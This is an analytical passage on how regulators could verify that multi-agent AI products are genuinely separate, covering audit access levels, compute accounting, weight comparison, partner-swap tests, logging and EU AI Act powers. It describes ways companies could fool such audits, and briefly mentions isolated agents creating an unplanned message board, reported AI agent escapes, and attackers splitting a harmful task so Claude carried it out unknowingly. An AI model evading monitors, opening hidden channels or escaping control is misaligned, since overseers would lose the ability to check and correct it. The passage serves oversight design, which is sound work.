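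Hotel guests in Las Vegas claimed that several hotels had broken competition law by licensing the same pricing software. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case because separate contracts with the same supplier did not unlawfully restrain trade. That rule may suit competition law, which is concerned with agreements, but it does not help a regulator whose concern is that separate companies will make the same decision because they use the same program.

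Banking law offers a better model. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, limits what a bank can lend to one borrower to 25% of the bank's core (Tier 1) capital. A bank must count separately owned borrowers as one if the failure of one would probably cause the others to fail. One sign of this is that they get most of their funding from the same source and couldn't replace it. A bank with €1 billion of core capital could lend €100 million each to three unrelated companies, but if all three depended on the same funder, the combined €300 million would exceed the €250 million limit.

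A base model could be treated like the shared funder. If a law required several independent agents to check an important decision, agents that relied on the same base model would count as one, whoever owned them. Shared errors would be harder to prove than shared funding, because a loan appears in a company's accounts but shared errors have to be found by testing. The banking rule also puts the duty on the lender, which chose to rely on all three borrowers, rather than on the borrowers, who may not know of each other. In the financial-report system, the lender's equivalent would be the company that combines the four agents and sells the report.

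## How a regulator could verify an architecture, and what it could regulate instead

The company that sells the financial report knows, or can find out, what its four agents run on and who controls them. A regulator has to get that information from the company and then check it. The easiest check would be to order some reports and study them, but the regulator would learn very little from them about how the company made the system.

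### What outputs leave out

Auditors with black-box access can choose a system's inputs and see only its outputs. White-box access adds the weights and the model's internal calculations. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also describes outside-the-box access, which covers code, training data, documents and deployment details. The paper points out that black-box access hides which subsystems an AI system contains. An auditor could not, for example, study a filter separately from the model behind it, or agent C separately from agent A.

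Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows about a black-box test can change the model's behaviour on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. A company that recognised the regulator's questions could easily cheat on a test of shared errors in this way, by making C answer some of the questions differently from A.

When Google lobbied the EU over the draft AI Act in 2021, it said that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated, but it has some merit for performance. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, partly because black-box tests do not depend on a system's inner workings and show how it would really behave. They show this only if the company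 gives auditors the same system as its customers. Even then, outputs are poor evidence of what the system consists of.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes how much access and information outside evaluators could receive. The intermediate level of access, called grey-box, includes the probabilities that a model gives to each token, which the output test for common ancestry needs. Only the most comprehensive level of disclosure includes the design of the agent scaffolding, the program that writes the prompts and runs the loop around a model. An evaluator given less information could learn which tools a model has without learning how the program divides work among agents.

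### Declaration and records

A regulator could begin with the applicant's own statement and add more intrusive checks in stages. In the first stage, the applicant would list every model and agent in the product, who made and runs each one, and who can change its weights, rewrite its instructions or shut it down. It would also say how the agents are separate, because showing that they have different owners requires different evidence from showing that they make errors independently.

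The regulator needs no access to the product for this stage and can check the owners against company registers. An honest description of the copied build would be enough to decide the case under any rule that requires separate weights. A dishonest company can leave things out, but the regulator can then punish it for the statement it made. The EU already requires something similar for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4*, their technical documentation must explain how the software components build on or feed into each other.

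The second stage covers contracts, training records and logs of computer use. This check fails if the company hides a training run. One remedy is compute accounting, which compares the number of operations a company's chips could have performed with the number shown in its records. Suppose the chips could have performed 10^25 operations in a year and the records account for 9 × 10^24. The missing tenth may be idle time, but it could easily include a short round of joint training.

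*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much work it would take to rule this out. It proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies, with very uncertain cost estimates.

| Assurance | Length | Estimated cost | What an audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
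| Moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| High | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Sabotaged monitoring, or collusion between several parties |
| Very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues designed these levels for safety and security in general, but a hidden round of joint training is the same kind of problem. At the high level, auditors could find large undisclosed training runs. Only the very high level is meant to find small ones. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered that level infeasible, but thought it might be ready by late 2027 with enough investment. For now, a regulator that relies on training records has to accept that a determined company could falsify them.

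### Weights and errors

In the third stage, an auditor compares the models' weights for signs of common ancestry. If one company holds all four models, the auditor can run the comparison on the company's servers. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, an arrangement that would allow this, in which the auditor can run any process on a model but cannot copy its parameters.

The independent build is harder to check because the test needs two companies' weights in the same place, and neither company will want to send its weights to the other. A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip whose contents other users of the machine cannot read, might solve this. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such enclaves with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Proving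 that different companies' models really are separate may therefore be harder than testing four related models from a single company.

The auditor also has to confirm that customers get the model the company submitted. Brundage and colleagues suggest taking a statistical signature of the tested model and looking for it in the deployed one.

A weight comparison should identify the fine-tuned build, but it will miss models that a company distilled into new networks. The third stage therefore also needs a test for shared errors. To run that test, the regulator must be able to question each model separately and must keep its questions secret.

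### Partner swaps

In the fourth stage, the regulator replaces some agents with unfamiliar ones of similar skill and measures how much the product's results worsen. It needs permission to run the agents in new combinations, a message format the company has already published, and preferably a second team of agents the developer trained the same way. The regulator has reason to demand an explanation if the drop is large, but a small drop does not clear the company.

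This stage also takes time. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most outside evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that the outside evaluators of two Claude models from 2025 had about a week. A week is hardly enough to find suitable partners, connect them and repeat the runs that fail.

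### Live traffic and later changes

The fifth stage is to observe the product in use. The regulator would need logs of messages, tool calls and shared files, and some access to the computers that run the agents. It could use the logs to check whether supposedly separate agents write to one notebook, or whether requests to two different models reuse the same cached text. It could also find unplanned connections, like the message board that OpenAI's isolated agents created.

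A regulator cannot tell from traffic logs that two agents that do not communicate will make the same mistake. The logs may also contain customers' confidential data, so the regulator may have to work with samples. A company that wants to deceive the regulator can leave one channel out of the logs.

A regulator could use accident reports to decide when to look again, but current reporting rules may not suit groups of agents. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticised the European Commission's draft guidelines on serious incidents for assuming that one system causes each incident. They give the example of Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to each other until prices rose, without any explicit coordination. If the four companies in the independent build caused harm in this way, each might conclude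 that its own agent had worked properly and that it had nothing to report.

The last stage is to repeat the checks when the system changes. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because a company may add a tool, relax a filter or change how it routes requests between models. They recommend that findings lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. A certificate of separateness could lapse when the company replaces a base model, trains the agents together, gives them shared memory or gains control of another company's agent.

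Some of these changes are easy to detect. For each set of weights, a regulator could keep a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Adding a shared notebook would not change the hash, so the regulator would also have to monitor the program around the models. If a product changes every week, the regulator has to either recheck it constantly or list the kinds of changes that are too small to matter. With such a list, a company could make a large change in several small steps.

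### What the checks should find

The table shows the result each check should give if the company cooperates. "Measured" means that published experiments on comparable models support the entry, and "expected" means that the entry is an inference. The first row follows from how the builds are defined.

| Check | Copied | Fine-tuned | Jointly trained | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration and records | One model | Four models from one base | Four models, one shared reward | Four models, four companies |
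| Weights | Identical, by definition | Related (measured) | Unrelated (expected) | Unrelated (measured) |
| Shared errors | Very frequent (measured) | Frequent (expected) | Could be rare or frequent (expected) | Fairly frequent (measured) |
| Partner swap | Small drop, unless the copies share a habit (expected) | Small drop (expected) | Large drop, unless trained with varied partners (expected) | Small drop (expected) |
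| Live traffic | One operator, possibly a shared cache (expected) | One operator, separate caches (expected) | Possibly messages that outsiders misread (expected) | Four operators and a public protocol (expected) |

The measured entries for shared errors come mainly from small models, so the figures for leading models could differ. The partner-swap row contains only expectations because there are no published tests.

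If one company trained the models jointly and four companies now run them, only the records and the partner swap are likely to distinguish the jointly trained build from the independent one. The jointly trained build is the hardest to verify because the company that trained the models writes the records and can train its agents to do well in a swap. Fortunately, almost any stage of verification would identify the copied build, which is the cheapest way to fake a distributed architecture.

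### What an error rate means in practice

Suppose 100 companies apply to have their products treated as distributed, and 20 of the products are shams. The procedure catches 90% of shams and wrongly flags 5% of genuine products. It therefore catches 18 shams and flags 4 of the 80 genuine products. Of the 78 products that pass, 2 are shams.

If companies learn how the tests work and detection falls to 40%, the procedure catches only 8 shams and passes 12. A second test that catches half of those 12 and wrongly flags another 5% of the genuine products would help, but it would not restore the original result.

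| Procedure | Genuine products passed | Shams passed | Shams as a share of all passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before gaming | 76 | 2 | 2.6% |
| After gaming | 76 | 12 | 13.6% |
| After gaming, with a second test | 72 | 6 | 7.7% |

The regulator would not notice the gaming from its own statistics, because the number of products that pass rises from 78 to 88, which looks like better compliance. A flag also becomes weaker evidence that a product is a sham, because 4 of 22 flagged products are genuine before the gaming and 4 of 12 after it. To measure how often its inspectors detect shams, the regulator could build its own and submit them under invented names, although this would only test methods of evasion that it had thought of.

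Whether a 40% detection rate is good enough depends on the penalty. The €300 million fine from the earlier example would still deter shams at that rate if the regulator could impose it for every sham it detected.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission has had powers to investigate general-purpose models since August 2026. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets it request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. This should cover training records when they bear on an existing duty. For example, the Commission could request these records when deciding whether four specialist models are really one model above the compute threshold. It could not use this power just to find out whether a product is distributed, because the Act has no rule about that.

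*Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model when the provider's information is not enough to assess compliance. The Office can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Commission's scientific panel, but only if the law already classes the model as having systemic risk. A team of four models that are each below the threshold would not qualify on the second ground unless the Commission had designated at least one of them.

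When the European Commission may evaluate a model, its access can extend to everything the provider's employees have. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. That would be enough for weight comparisons and probably for many partner swaps. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would record its access, which would help keep test questions secret. The list does not mention training records, so the Commission would have to request those under Article 91.

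Article 93 lets the Commission request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that refuses a request, denies access or supplies misleading information, deliberately or through negligence.

Each of these provisions concerns a single model and its provider. The Commission could send requests to four providers and run their models together, but the text does not clearly allow it to evaluate the models as a group.

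The Commission has separate powers over some complete systems. Since the 2026 amendment, *Article 75* has put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems built by the provider of the underlying model or by another company in the same undertaking. A group therefore cannot change its supervisor by moving the system into a sister company. *Article 75a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets the office investigate these systems by inspecting premises, copying records, questioning staff, and ordering a company to keep data and explain how its system works. These are the right powers for examining an orchestrator, but the office can enter only premises inside the EU, and many developers' offices and computers are elsewhere.

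The copied and fine-tuned builds would normally fall under these powers, as would the jointly trained build if one company ran it. The independent build would probably fall mostly to national authorities, although the article has no explicit rule for a system in which the seller's own model is one of four. A national authority that cannot get information about a model while investigating a high-risk system can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The EU's strongest powers therefore apply where a nominal split is most likely, except when a company has sold its agents to outside firms and kept control by contract.

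The Commission has not yet publicly used most of these powers. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that its first formal requests concerned safety, security, copyright and summaries of training data, and that one set went to more than 30 companies. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI but had so far sent them only requests for information.

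Staffing may limit a regulator more than the law does. Christoph notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Verifying architectures would take time from the same experts.

### What an agent's identity proves

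Identifiers for agents would make some of this work easier. In a June 2026 post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes a task that passes through three companies' agents in turn. If the result causes harm, a court may be unable to tell which agent was responsible, because nobody recorded what passed between them. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who developed it. Each agent would also need an identity that others can verify. The US standards agency NIST made agent identity a research priority in February 2026, but no law yet requires it.

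In the financial-report system, a signed message from C could prove that a wrong figure came from an agent registered to a particular company, so the customer would know whom to ask about it. The identifier would not show that C is independent of A, because the company behind the copied build could obtain four valid identifiers for four copies of one model, just as it could register them as four algorithmic corporations.

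A public registry would be more useful if it listed each agent's base model. It could show that four vendors were renting the same model, which the vendors might not know. But companies would write their own entries, and a distilled model would appear as a new one. A registry can establish where an agent came from and who is responsible for it, and it can help a regulator choose which agents to test for common ancestry. Registration would cost a small firm little compared with an audit. In an open network, members could refuse messages from unregistered agents, though this would shut out people who run open-source agents anonymously.

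### Testing what the whole system can do

A regulator could avoid most of these problems by testing the assembled product for dangerous abilities, with its real tools and permissions. It would apply the same duties to a single model and a team of models that perform equally well. A company would then gain no regulatory advantage by splitting its model, and the regulator would not have to define "distributed".

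Brundage and colleagues explain that testing the parts is not enough, because a model that refuses harmful requests in an ordinary chat may still contribute to harm when a program links many of its actions together. Fernández Ashman and colleagues recount an example that Anthropic reported in November 2025. Attackers divided an attack into tasks that looked harmless, and Claude carried them out without detecting their purpose.

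EU law could move in this direction. The European Commission calls training compute an imperfect measure of generality and capability, and says it may use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. These benchmarks would still test single models, so lawmakers would probably have to extend the approach to systems.

Capability tests have their own weaknesses. Evaluators can miss an ability because they gave the system poor instructions or had too little time, and the abilities of a team of agents can change when its owner adds a tool. The tests also can't show whether the agents would fail independently. Four copies of one model could get the same score as four unrelated models but have a very different risk of all making the same mistake.

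Testing costs would fall hardest on small firms. A firm with $5 million in annual revenue would spend 6% of it on a test that cost $300,000, the price of the cheapest audit in Brundage and colleagues' estimate. The regulator could limit the tests to products whose models exceed a combined compute threshold. It could also let a small firm rely on its supplier's results if the firm has added no important tools. An open network could form too many teams for anyone to test them all. Thirty agents, for example, could form 27,405 different teams of four. The regulator would therefore have to test the most capable agents together and put the remaining duties on whoever runs the orchestrator.

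### Regulating the company

Proposals for entity-based regulation, which became prominent in 2025, would place duties on the company that develops advanced AI instead of on each model. A company whose revenue or research spending passed a threshold would have to manage the risks of everything it builds, including systems it uses only internally. It could not avoid these duties by dividing one model into four, because all four would still belong to it.

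Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that the company is the most important unit to audit, because an accurate audit of its best-known product can still miss a riskier system elsewhere. They would examine a company's models and systems, computing hardware and decision-making. An auditor with access to all of these would see the four agents, the orchestrator and any joint training in the same set of records. California's SB 53 partly takes this company-level approach through its revenue test, but that test applies only to developers of models above the compute threshold.

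A company regulated in this way would have a reason to split itself up instead of its model. Competition law has dealt with that problem for decades, and its rules on affiliates and control would carry over fairly well. The more serious gap is that a small company could have a dangerous system, perhaps distilled from a larger model or built from open weights. Regulators would need capability tests for such cases.

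This is the cheapest alternative for small firms below the threshold. For a company with $500 million in revenue, a $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of revenue. This alternative is also the least suitable for open networks, because each of the four companies in the independent build might have excellent safety practices while nobody is responsible for what their agents do together. Srinivasan suggests one possible solution, which is to presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility unless the developer shows otherwise. An individual who runs a free orchestrator could hardly meet the same duties as a large company, so the law would need a limit based on size or commercial use.

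### Presuming that a product is one system

Lawmakers could also keep a rule about architecture but shift the burden of proof to the applicant. Agents sold or run together would count as one system until the applicant showed that they were separate. EU competition law makes a similar presumption about parent companies and their wholly owned subsidiaries. The case for a presumption is even stronger here because the company has the weights, contracts and training records, while the regulator may not know which records exist.

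The applicant would have to provide evidence for the kind of separateness it claims. If it claimed separate control, it would submit contracts and show that no company could change or stop the others' agents. If it claimed independent errors, it would submit the models to be tested for common ancestry and shared mistakes. Missing records would count against the applicant, so hiding a file would no longer help, although forging one still could.

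The presumption would not make the tests more accurate. In the example above, 4 genuine products would still fail, but their companies would only have to follow the rules for single systems while they gathered better evidence, and would not be fined without proof of a sham. The 12 shams that passed by gaming the tests would still pass, unless the regulator also demanded stronger evidence.

This approach would be especially hard for small firms. A firm that rents models from two large developers has no access to their weights and may not be able to show that the models are unrelated. The regulator could let developers obtain one certificate of ancestry per model for all their customers to use. An open network may have no applicant, and its membership can change every hour. It would then count as one system by default, but lawmakers would still have to specify who carries the duties. Otherwise,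 the presumption could make every volunteer in the network responsible for all the others.

### The case for keeping a rule about architecture

None of these alternatives fully replaces a rule about architecture. Capability tests measure what a system can do on the day of the test, but not whether somebody could stop one agent without stopping the others, or whether a second model would catch the first one's mistake. A company can have good management and still rely on one base model for every safety check. Regulators who care about those properties will eventually have to examine how the system is built.

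Evaluators may fail to find a dangerous ability, especially in a system that can do things nobody thought to test. A gateway that stops an agent with access to data from running code reduces some risks whether or not evaluators have found them. Engineers likewise use barriers and independent backups without waiting until they can list every possible failure.

This is a better argument for narrow rules than for a general reward for distribution. A law could require that two models checking the same medical decision have no common ancestor and make few of the same mistakes. Another could require a working gateway between agents that read untrusted documents and agents that run code. An inspector could test the gateway by sending a prohibited message and checking whether it gets through. Neither rule would require anyone to decide whether the whole product is one system or many.

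Even under narrow rules, a small firm would have to pay for a second model, and an open network would need a way to enforce the gateway on members who join without needing permission. But lawmakers could limit each rule to uses where a shared mistake or a missing barrier could do serious harm, which would exempt other small firms and networks.
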